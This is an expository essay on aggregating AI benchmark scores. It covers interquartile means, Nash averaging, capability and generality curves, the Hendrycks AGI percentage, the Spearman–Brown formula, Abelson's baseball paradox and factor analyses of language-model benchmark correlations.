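Training takes a lot of computing, so researchers often trained a program only a few times per game and published a single average. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) were concerned that another few runs might have reversed the ranking by chance. They proposed reporting a range of plausible values and replacing the mean and median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the middle half. It changes less from one set of runs to the next than the median does,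 and a few enormous scores cannot dominate it. But dropping the lowest quarter also hides the failures that Agent57's designers set out to fix. In the four-task example, it removes the specialist's zero and one of its perfect scores, so the specialist leads by 0.75 to 0.6.

### Duplicated tasks

Counting task D twice was enough to put the generalist ahead, and such double counting can easily happen by accident in a long list of tests. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that tasks that look different may require identical skills. Each additional task of this kind shifts the average in favour of agents that have those skills. They wanted ratings that stay the same when someone adds a copy of a task, so that evaluators could include every test they have.

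Nash averaging treats the table of scores as a game between two players. One player picks an agent and the other picks a task. The first player gains the agent's score on that task, and the second player loses the same amount. Each player can choose at random, with any odds. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only their own odds. The method uses the task player's equilibrium odds as the weights for averaging each agent's scores. If there is more than one equilibrium, it uses the one that spreads the odds most evenly.

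| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | Mean with three copies of task 2 | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this example, the equilibrium gives task 1 a weight of 40% and task 2 a weight of 60%. The first player would always pick X if task 2 had less weight, and always Y if it had more. Adding two more copies of task 2 moves agent X from first to last on the ordinary mean. The Nash averages don't change, because the three copies share the 60% weight.

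X and Y tie because the first player does equally well with either when the task player chooses tasks with its best odds. Such ties can make Nash averaging less favorable to programs than an ordinary mean, because the task player will pick the tasks that programs do badly, however well they do the rest. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to Atari games in 2018, human performance tied with the best programs, and they concluded that AI had probably not yet surpassed people at the games.

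*Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that immunity to copies is now useful for language models too, because they must answer a huge variety of prompts that draw on overlapping skills. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium may put weight on only a few tasks, leaving most of the data unused. An evaluator also has no way to make an important task count for more, because repeating it has no effect. How serious these faults are depends on what the rating is for. Nash averaging is better suited to a buyer who worries about facing the least favorable tasks than to one who knows which tasks will come up.

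### Tests as voters

Evaluators can avoid putting scores on a common scale by using only the order in which each test ranks the agents. Because the number of tests is finite, Arrow's theorem on voting then applies, with each test counted as a voter. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes the result as a trade-off between desirable properties. For example, if evaluators average each agent's ranks, a third agent's results can change which of the other two ranks higher.

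Under average rank, adding a new model can change the order of the others. Suppose that model A beats model B on three tests and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a third model, C, joins and comes last on the three tests that A won and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, because adding C doesn't affect the other models' means. But then the tests need a common scale again, and if the evaluator rescales each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, a new model can still change the order of the others.

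In *Inherent Trade-offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much this matters in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks in a benchmark differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant, such as adding weak models. If every task ranked the models in the same order, no choice of weights could change the overall ranking, but the extra tasks would add no information about which model is better. Measuring general capability requires a wide range of tasks, but that range also makes the overall ranking less stable.

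### Separating level from breadth

A single average doesn't separate the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do from how evenly it performs across them. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that both average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, with a variance of 0.002, while the other gets four perfect scores and a zero, with a variance of 0.16. But low variance is a good sign of generality only if the tasks are about equally difficult. If some are much harder, any normal agent will do better on the easy ones, and its scores will vary for that reason alone.

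Hernández-Orallo therefore starts from a measure of each task's difficulty and plots the agent's success rate at each level. The agent's capability is the area under this curve. Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, the two measures are

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

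generality = 1 / √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

The quantity under the root is zero for a perfect step, which makes generality infinite. This quantity grows as an agent's successes move from easy tasks to hard ones. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, three very different agents can have the same capability.

| Agent | Capability | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | infinite |
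| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything harder | 5 | 0.14 |

These definitions come close to what people mean when they say that a more intelligent agent succeeds at more things. If two agents have infinite generality, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves. High capability alone does not guarantee this, because each agent may solve tasks that the other fails.

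Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later found that capability and generality often rank test-takers differently in real results. When they gave 23 mazes to 496 people, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.03. About 13% of the people had a negative generality score on a rescaled version of the measure, meaning that they tended to fail on the easier mazes and solve the harder ones. In a test of letter sequences, two simple programs built around regular steps through the alphabet scored well on capability but were less general than most of the 48 people who took it. The programs solved some difficult sequences of the kind they were built for but failed on easy ones with a different pattern.

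The results depend on the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo notes that switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve, and with it an agent's measured capability. The scale can also bias a comparison between people and machines. A program that multiplies huge numbers instantly but misreads a simple picture will look oddly specialised if difficulty means how many people fail at a task. If difficulty instead means how much computation a task needs, many people will look oddly specialised, since they find recognising faces easy and long division hard.

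### A percentage score for general intelligence

The dispute over averages became prominent in 2025, when 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a numerical definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. The definition covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the score, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

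| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that cannot retain anything new loses the same 10 points as one that is merely slow, even though the first seems to lack something that general intelligence requires. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this, writing that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside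 the total.

Fourati proposes replacing the ordinary mean with an average of the generalised mean over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then falls to 7% and GPT-5 to 24%. Fourati supports this by noting that the new figures are close to the models' scores on two hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on one, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on the other. This is weak evidence, because the percentages on a reasoning test depend on how hard its designers made the questions.

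The stricter average, the geometric mean, is also very sensitive to how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would give about 39%. Nobody can measure the difference between a memory score of 1% and one of a millionth, so most of the gap between 16% and 39% comes from an arbitrary choice. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that matches GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30%. Its ordinary mean is only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 54%, compared with 16%.

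The disagreement is about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which seems to favour Fourati's approach over their own total. But they also describe how developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it very long documents to read each time, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. They think these workarounds are brittle and expensive, and that long documents fail as a substitute for memory when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, the ordinary mean is a fair guide to ability on short tasks but overstates it on long ones, and no single value of p will suit both.

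Changing the domains or their weights can matter as much as changing the formula. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the total weight to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks in the other four domains and none in that one would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not the body it controls. The weights within each domain matter too. GPT-5 gets 60% for auditory processing because speech recognition, its best audio skill, carries 40% of that domain's marks. With equal weights for the five audio skills, it would get 33%.

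*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends the definition on one point, that nobody can quietly drop the domains a favoured system fails, because psychologists had already settled the list. But the theory doesn't dictate the weights or how to adapt the tests to machines, and the paper asks developers of such a score to disclose those choices.

### Equal steps and equal gains

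Even when everyone accepts the same index, a ten-point gain at the bottom may not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain at the top. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has this property. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Each extra point represents one more correct answer, but not a fixed amount of mathematical ability.

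IQ has the same limitation. The gaps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only because psychologists fit the scores to a bell curve, so they may not reflect equal differences in intelligence. More elaborate indices, including the Epoch Capabilities Index for language models, get their intervals from an assumed curve relating capability to test scores. Other curves can fit the data about as well and give different intervals.

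The problem remains even when the unit is clearly real, as time is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to time, that update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder. On that view, each doubling of the time horizon is a similar step in ability, and Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 steps ahead. METR's data fit either reading, since each extra 6 percentage points of success on its tasks goes with roughly one doubling.

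Lewis accepts that a better theory might eventually provide a proper scale, as physics did for temperature. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, and physicists gradually worked out why. Measures of AI disagree much more, with some rising linearly and others exponentially. For now, Lewis thinks we can usually use them to judge which of two models is better, but not by how much.

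That is less reassuring for an average than for a single test, because an average depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If we replace every score in the four-task example with its square root, the two agents keep the same order on every task. But the generalist's mean becomes 0.77 and the specialist's 0.68, so the generalist now leads. Choosing p in the generalised mean amounts to choosing how to stretch the scale before averaging. Only an agent that leads on every task, as Agent57 did against the human benchmark on Atari, is sure to stay ahead however we stretch each scale.

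## Why an average predicts other averages better than single outcomes

Evaluators who choose different tasks can rank the same agents differently, but their rankings will mostly agree if each evaluator uses many tasks and the tasks have even a little in common. This agreement comes from aggregation, which means adding up or averaging many results. An agent's score on one task depends partly on abilities that help with other tasks, and partly on luck and the quirks of that task. When many scores are added, luck and quirks tend to cancel because they raise some scores and lower others, while the effects of the shared abilities accumulate. An agent's total on one set of tasks is therefore a good guide to its total on another set, but a much poorer guide to its score on a single new task, because nothing cancels that task's own quirks.

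### Fifty weakly related tasks

Suppose that scores on any two tasks correlate at r = 0.2 across a population of agents. The score on one task then explains only 4% of the variance in the score on another.

We can add up scores on 50 such tasks after rescaling each task's scores to have a variance of 1. The covariance of two tasks is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which here is 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. The variance of a sum is the total of the separate variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. The 50 variances add up to 50, and the 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs add 2,450 × 0.2 = 490, so the variance of the sum is 540.

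Now take another 50 tasks. Each task in the first set has a covariance of 0.2 with each task in the second, so the two sums have a covariance of 50 × 50 × 0.2 = 500. Dividing by both standard deviations, each √540, gives a correlation of 500/540, or 0.93. Averages have the same correlation as sums. For any number of tasks n,

correlation between two n-task averages = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Psychologists use it to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

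A single new task has a covariance of only 50 × 0.2 = 10 with the first sum. Dividing by √540, which is about 23.2, gives a correlation of 0.43. The general formula is

correlation between an n-task average and one new task = √r × √(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The second square root approaches 1 as n grows but never exceeds it, so the correlation can't exceed √r, which is about 0.45 here.

| Tasks in the average | Correlation with an average over as many new tasks | Correlation with one new task |
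|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The ceiling exists because most of what determines the score on a new task doesn't affect the scores on the old ones. In the simplest model that fits these correlations, 20% of the variance in each task comes from a factor all the tasks share, and 80% is specific to that task. An average over enough tasks measures the shared factor almost perfectly, but even a perfect measure of it would explain only 20% of the variance in the new task. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.45, the square root of 0.2. An average over fifty tasks already explains 18.5%, so testing agents on thousands more would improve the prediction very little.

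If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two agents at random, the one with the higher average over 50 tasks will also have the higher average over another 50 about 88% of the time. It will do better on a single new task about 64% of the time, and basing the first average on more tasks can't raise this above 65%.

Predictions can be more accurate when the tasks correlate more strongly. At r = 0.7 the ceiling is 0.84, and correlations between AI benchmarks are often higher than the 0.2 in this example. Knowing something about the new task also helps. Someone predicting crossword results should probably give vocabulary tests extra weight, whereas in the example every old task is equally related to the new one.

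The ceiling also applies to a whole population, not to every pair of agents in it. In the same model, an agent one standard deviation ahead of another in the shared ability wins on a new task about 64% of the time, and one four standard deviations ahead wins about 92% of the time. Yvain's example of the dog as a general is convincing because the gap in ability is so large.

### Repeating a task and changing it

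This result mattered in a long dispute among psychologists about whether people have stable personalities. How friendly someone is on one occasion only weakly predicts how friendly they will be on the next, so some psychologists doubted that traits such as friendliness explain much. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) recounts that in 1979 Seymour Epstein showed, for several kinds of response, that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions. In 1983 Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley called this the principle of aggregation. They argued that researchers studying child development had often found negligible correlations because they relied on single measurements.

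Averaging over occasions, however, is different from averaging over kinds of task. A person's average for this week may match last week's because the person has a stable trait, or because both weeks contained the same situations. Walter Mischel and Philip Peake emphasized this distinction in 1982. They found that college students behaved consistently from one occasion to the next in the same kind of situation, but that different signs of conscientiousness correlated only weakly with each other, even after averaging. Epstein disputed their argument in *The stability of confusion* (1983).

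The Spearman–Brown calculation assumed that the new tasks resemble the old ones, so it overstates how well an average predicts performance on tasks of a different kind. Suppose tasks of the same kind correlate at 0.2, but tasks of different kinds correlate at only 0.05. An average over 50 tasks of one kind then correlates at 0.23 with an average over 50 tasks of the other kind, compared with 0.93 if both sets were of the same kind. Adding more tasks can't raise the 0.23 above 0.25, because averaging removes the quirks of individual tasks but not the difference between the two kinds. The average over 50 tasks of one kind correlates at only 0.11 with a single task of the other kind.

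### Many games between the same two players

Luck also averages out when the same two players meet repeatedly. Suppose the stronger player has a 55% chance of winning each game, there are no draws, and the result of one game doesn't affect the others. That player will win most of the games in an 11-game match 63% of the time, in a 101-game match about 84% of the time, and in a 1,001-game match over 99.9% of the time.

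The stronger player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical swing due to luck grows only with its square root. After 101 games, the expected lead and the typical swing are both about 10 wins. After 1,001 games, the expected lead is about 100 wins and the typical swing is about 32, so the stronger player would very rarely lose overall.

This depends on the games being independent. Suppose the stronger player has a 65% chance of winning each game on good days and a 45% chance on bad days, and that half of all days are good. The chance of winning a single game is still 55%. But if all 1,001 games take place on one day, the player almost always wins the match on a good day and almost always loses it on a bad one, so the chance of winning the match is about 50%, slightly worse than for a single game. Spreading the games over many days fixes this, because good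 and bad days then cancel too.

Even a slight correlation between games limits how much playing more of them helps. If the luck in any two games correlates at just 0.01, an endless match is no more informative than 100 independent games, and the 55% player's chance of winning it stays at about 84%. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in a short run of games, but an ordinary rule or piece of equipment that suits one side could cause it.

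Repetition doesn't help the stronger player when the first encounter settles everything. If the loser of the first game cannot play again, the stronger player's chance is still 55%. For an agent that has to win every encounter, repetition lowers the chance of success, since a 99% chance of winning each one gives only a 37% chance of winning 100 in a row.

### Abelson's paradox

Baseball shows how little skill can matter on one occasion. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) calculated how much of the variance in the result of a single turn comes from differences in skill among major-league players. He used each player's long-run batting average as the measure of skill.

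He took these averages to have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025. If a hit counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance of a single result is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197. The variance in skill is 0.025², or 0.000625. Skill therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the variance in a single result.

Abelson thought this was much too small, so he asked graduate students and faculty in Yale's psychology department the question. The median of their 61 answers was 25%, and only one person guessed too low. When he told his colleague the real figure, the colleague asked whether it meant that the difference between George Brett, a star hitter, and Len Sakata, a weak one, didn't matter. Abelson replied that skill explains just 1.3% of the variance in one turn at bat even if we compare only batters who average 0.320 with batters who average 0.220.

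We can explain the paradox with the Spearman–Brown formula by treating each turn at bat as a task. Two turns by the same batter correlate at about 0.003 across the league, so r is 0.003 and the ceiling is its square root, about 0.06. Even someone who knew every batter's true average could barely predict a single turn. But James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University who drafted a reply to Abelson in 1986, calculated that a player's record over 400 randomly chosen turns correlates at 0.74 with the player's true average.

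Hanley also worked out how many turns at bat it takes to tell the 0.320 batter from the 0.220 batter by results alone. After one turn each, there is a 60% chance that both get a hit or both fail, so the observer has to guess at random. If only one gets a hit, it is the worse batter almost 40% of the time. The chance of picking the worse batter falls to about 35% after five turns each, 20% after 25, and 5% after 100.

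Abelson concluded that skill hardly matters in a single turn at bat but matters a great deal over a season. It matters still more for a team, because scoring usually takes several hits close together, and a team with many good batters produces these clusters more often. A manager choosing a substitute to get one hit has very little control over the result.

### Whether small advantages really add up

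Many psychologists have applied Abelson's reasoning outside baseball. Funder and Ozer (2019) describe a correlation of 0.05 as very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential "in the not-very long run". By the same argument, a slight edge in general capability would become a large advantage for any agent that acts often enough.

Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that baseball is the most favorable case possible. Abelson measured skill by the long-run batting average and then used it to predict hits, which add up to that same average. Given enough turns, skill so measured must explain 100% of the variance. Someone who predicts success from a different quantity, such as a test score, has no such guarantee. Berggren and Flake divide the causes of a result into stable ones, which persist from one trial to the next,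 and unstable ones, which cancel in the long run. The share of variance that a predictor explains in the long run is then

long-run share = stable variance from the predictor / (stable variance from the predictor + stable variance from everything else)

For example, suppose that in a single negotiation 1% of the variance in profit comes from stable differences in the negotiators' test scores, 9% from stable differences in their employers' wealth, and 90% from luck. Over many negotiations the luck averages out, and test scores explain 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the variance in average profit, up from 1%. Wealth explains the other 90%, and averaging over more negotiations won't change that split. Averaging increases the share of variance explained by every stable advantage, including advantages that have nothing to do with intelligence.

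A predictor's share can also shrink. If a test mainly measures how alert someone is that morning, it may predict that day's results quite well but be useless for predicting the year's. The effect of an influence may also fade with repetition as people get used to it or act to counter it. For these reasons, *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, a reply to an article defending small effects, demands evidence or a falsifiable argument from anyone who says that a small effect accumulates. It cites research on the Implicit Association Test, whose supporters claimed such accumulation without demonstrating it. Sauer and Drummond (2023), in *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, accept that small effects can matter in the long run, but warn that researchers may extrapolate too far or may not have measured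 what they think they have.

A sceptic could object to aggregation even where advantages do add up. Averaging enough tasks can turn correlations of 0.2 into one of 0.93, but people and machines face one decision at a time, and for each decision the correlation is still at most 0.45. On this view, the high figure comes from the researcher's arithmetic and doesn't describe any event that anyone will experience.

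W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a psychology textbook chapter, gives the usual reply. When we call someone friendly or conscientious, we usually mean how they will act over the long run, which is also what we want to know when choosing a roommate or an employee. An employer receives the total of a year's work rather than the average, but the total is just as predictable. Hanley's comparison with exams supports this. If a student's grade rests on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, one picked at random is a poor guide to the grade, but that is no reason to distrust the grade.

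The reply works when the results add up and no single one is decisive. A company that gives an AI system thousands of small jobs, and can correct the ones that go wrong, can reasonably choose the system by its average. If the company has one job whose failure would ruin it, the average is a much weaker reason to expect success, and the company would do better to test the system on tasks as close to that job as possible.

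## The common factor in AI benchmark scores

The fifty-task example assumed that scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.2. Language models' scores on standard benchmarks correlate much more strongly, typically at about 0.7. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every test in a collection correlates positively with every other across a population. Charles Spearman found one in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, caused it. AI models show the same pattern. Part of it exists only because newer and larger models do better at everything, and the rest could arise without any single general ability.

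### How to extract a factor

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then use principal component analysis to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Dividing its variance by the number of tests gives the share of the table's total variance that it explains.

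If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the weights are all equal and

share explained by the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The share is about 22% for fifty tasks that correlate at 0.2 and 77% for five tests that correlate at 0.71. The formula also shows why using only a few tests makes the factor look stronger. Even if four tests are completely unrelated (r = 0), the first component still explains 25% of the variance.

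Factor analysis avoids this by treating each score as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that test, such as the effect of a confusing answer format. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains that principal component analysis amounts to the same model with the test-specific parts set to zero, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the components. If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first component explains 67% of the variance, while a single factor explains 50%. Percentages from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly, though the gap shrinks as the number of tests grows.

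Researchers can test whether chance alone would produce a first component as large as the one they found. They shuffle each column of the score table separately, which destroys any real correlation between columns, and then measure the first component of the shuffled tables.

### The size of the factor

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an early result in 2024. As Kearns recounts, they took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard of open models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The models' scores on twelve tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, and one factor explained 66% of the variance. They expected the separate groups of abilities that psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fit the scores acceptably.

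Later samples gave similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it above 0.76. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the order in which benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

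In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half the variance. A second, much smaller component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

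Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found something similar in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the scores were public, so they looked at subsets with no missing scores. The first component explained 78% to 90% of the variance in these subsets, and the first two together explained more than 90%. But the subsets were small, and the one with the most benchmarks covered 13 benchmarks and six models. When they filled in the missing scores and analysed the whole table, older Claude models again came near the top of the second component.

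The factor may be weaker for agentic tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the first component explains 74% of the variance among eight models that all ran in the same software. *Messier* (2026) covers 55 models and reports 55% across five broad groups of tasks, including programming and office work. The figure drops to between 25% and 34% when the analysis uses only the models' ranks on individual benchmarks. Some of that drop is expected because a group score averages over more tasks.

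In people, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), and scores on it also correlate with outcomes such as job performance. The figures for AI are mostly higher, but the populations are very different. Unlike a normal sample of people, a sample of AI models can include several generations, each designed to outperform the one before.

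### Newer and larger models

Suppose that an older generation of models averages 30 on each of two tests and a newer generation averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each generation. Suppose also that the two scores are uncorrelated within each generation. If half the models belong to each generation, the scores still correlate at 0.8 across the whole sample, but someone choosing among the newer models could not use one score to predict the other.

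Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on this effect. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models released that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that includes only models from a single year is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. The sample was 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs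 of benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Most of the common factor therefore remained, at least in this small sample. But companies often release a large model and a small one on the same day, so removing the effect of date doesn't remove the effect of size.

With data on 4,395 open models, Kearns could study the effect of size directly. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and all had scores on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The mean correlation between sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from parameter count and correlated the prediction errors. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. A correlation of 0.64 explains 41% of the variance and one of 0.48 explains 23%, so differences in size accounted for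 a large part of the agreement, but far from all of it.

Kearns makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives this some support, reporting a correlation of about 0.6 between Ilić and Gignac's factor and parameter count. In an ordinary factor analysis of the puzzles, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the sets shared. In Kearns's own model, which adjusts for size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. However, that model also rescales the scores, stretching the differences near the top and bottom of each test. Rescaling without the adjustment for size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor seems to have split because of the new scale, which is the kind of dependence on units that Lewis warned about.

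Whether researchers should adjust for size at all is also debatable. If larger models are more capable in general, the adjustment removes some of the general capability researchers want to measure. The full correlation is suitable for comparing a small model from 2023 with a large one from 2026, but the lower, size-adjusted correlation is better for choosing between two current models of similar size.

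### Whether the factor is shrinking

Krakauer argues that the factor was strongest in early 2024 and has since weakened. The argument is based on separate analyses of models from four periods, using four benchmarks (the five above without GPQA Diamond).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
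| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that until early 2024 every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model, so all abilities rose together. Companies then began to specialise, and in the last period they released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The last period contains only four models, too few for any conclusion. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, about one shuffled table in twenty had a first component of 64% or more. Four models would produce such values by chance even more often, and Krakauer accepts that the shuffling test doesn't work for so few. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it compares groups of only eight and seven models. When Krakauer instead added the models one at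 a time in order of release, the first component stayed above 90%. The tests may also cause a late fall, because strong models bunch together near the maximum score on an easy test and the small differences that remain are mostly noise.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark table and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with a mean of −0.24, and Krakauer took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But subtracting a component with nearly equal weights forces each model's five remainders to add up to about zero, so the correlations will average about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, so each pair probably has something in common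 besides the general factor.

### Shared data, preparation and duplicate tests

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that trains on more of this text will absorb more facts, worked mathematics and code. Its scores on all three will rise together even if getting better at one doesn't improve the others.

Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes the common practice of training models on material relevant to a test, and distinguishes it from cheating, where the model sees the actual questions. A model prepared for every popular test will beat one prepared for none, and this raises the correlations between those tests. It doesn't show that the better-prepared model would do well on an unfamiliar task.

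Uneven preparation can also hide a common factor, because a model may do well on a test its developer prepared for and badly on a similar one. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, rankings that had contradicted each other now largely agreed, and a single dimension could describe almost the whole table of scores. Agreement improved even among models from the same family. But the study measured how well a model can do after practice, not how it handles a task it meets for the first time.

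Near-duplicate tests also inflate the factor. If four tests are unrelated, each component explains 25% of the variance. Adding a copy of one test raises the first component's share to 40%, even though the original four tests are still unrelated. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that two real benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both draw heavily on knowledge, correlate more than the general factor can explain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged different versions of the same benchmark into one column to avoid this inflation.

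### Whether the factor is a cause

A factor summarises correlations, and different causes can produce the same correlations. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916 with a model that produces such correlations without any general ability.

Suppose a mind consists of 1,000 small abilities that vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1. Each test measures 500 of these abilities, chosen at random, and a person's score is their sum, so the variance of a score is 500. Two tests share about 250 abilities, because about half of the abilities in the first test will also be in the second. The abilities they don't share are uncorrelated, so the covariance between the two scores is about 250 and the correlation is about 250/500, or 0.5.

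The first component of ten such tests would explain about 55% of the variance, which is within the usual range for people. Yet each ability has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten tests, so about one of the 1,000 abilities would affect every score. If each test draws a share p of the abilities instead of half, the correlation between two tests is p, so a share of 73% would reproduce the mean correlation that Ilić and Gignac found.

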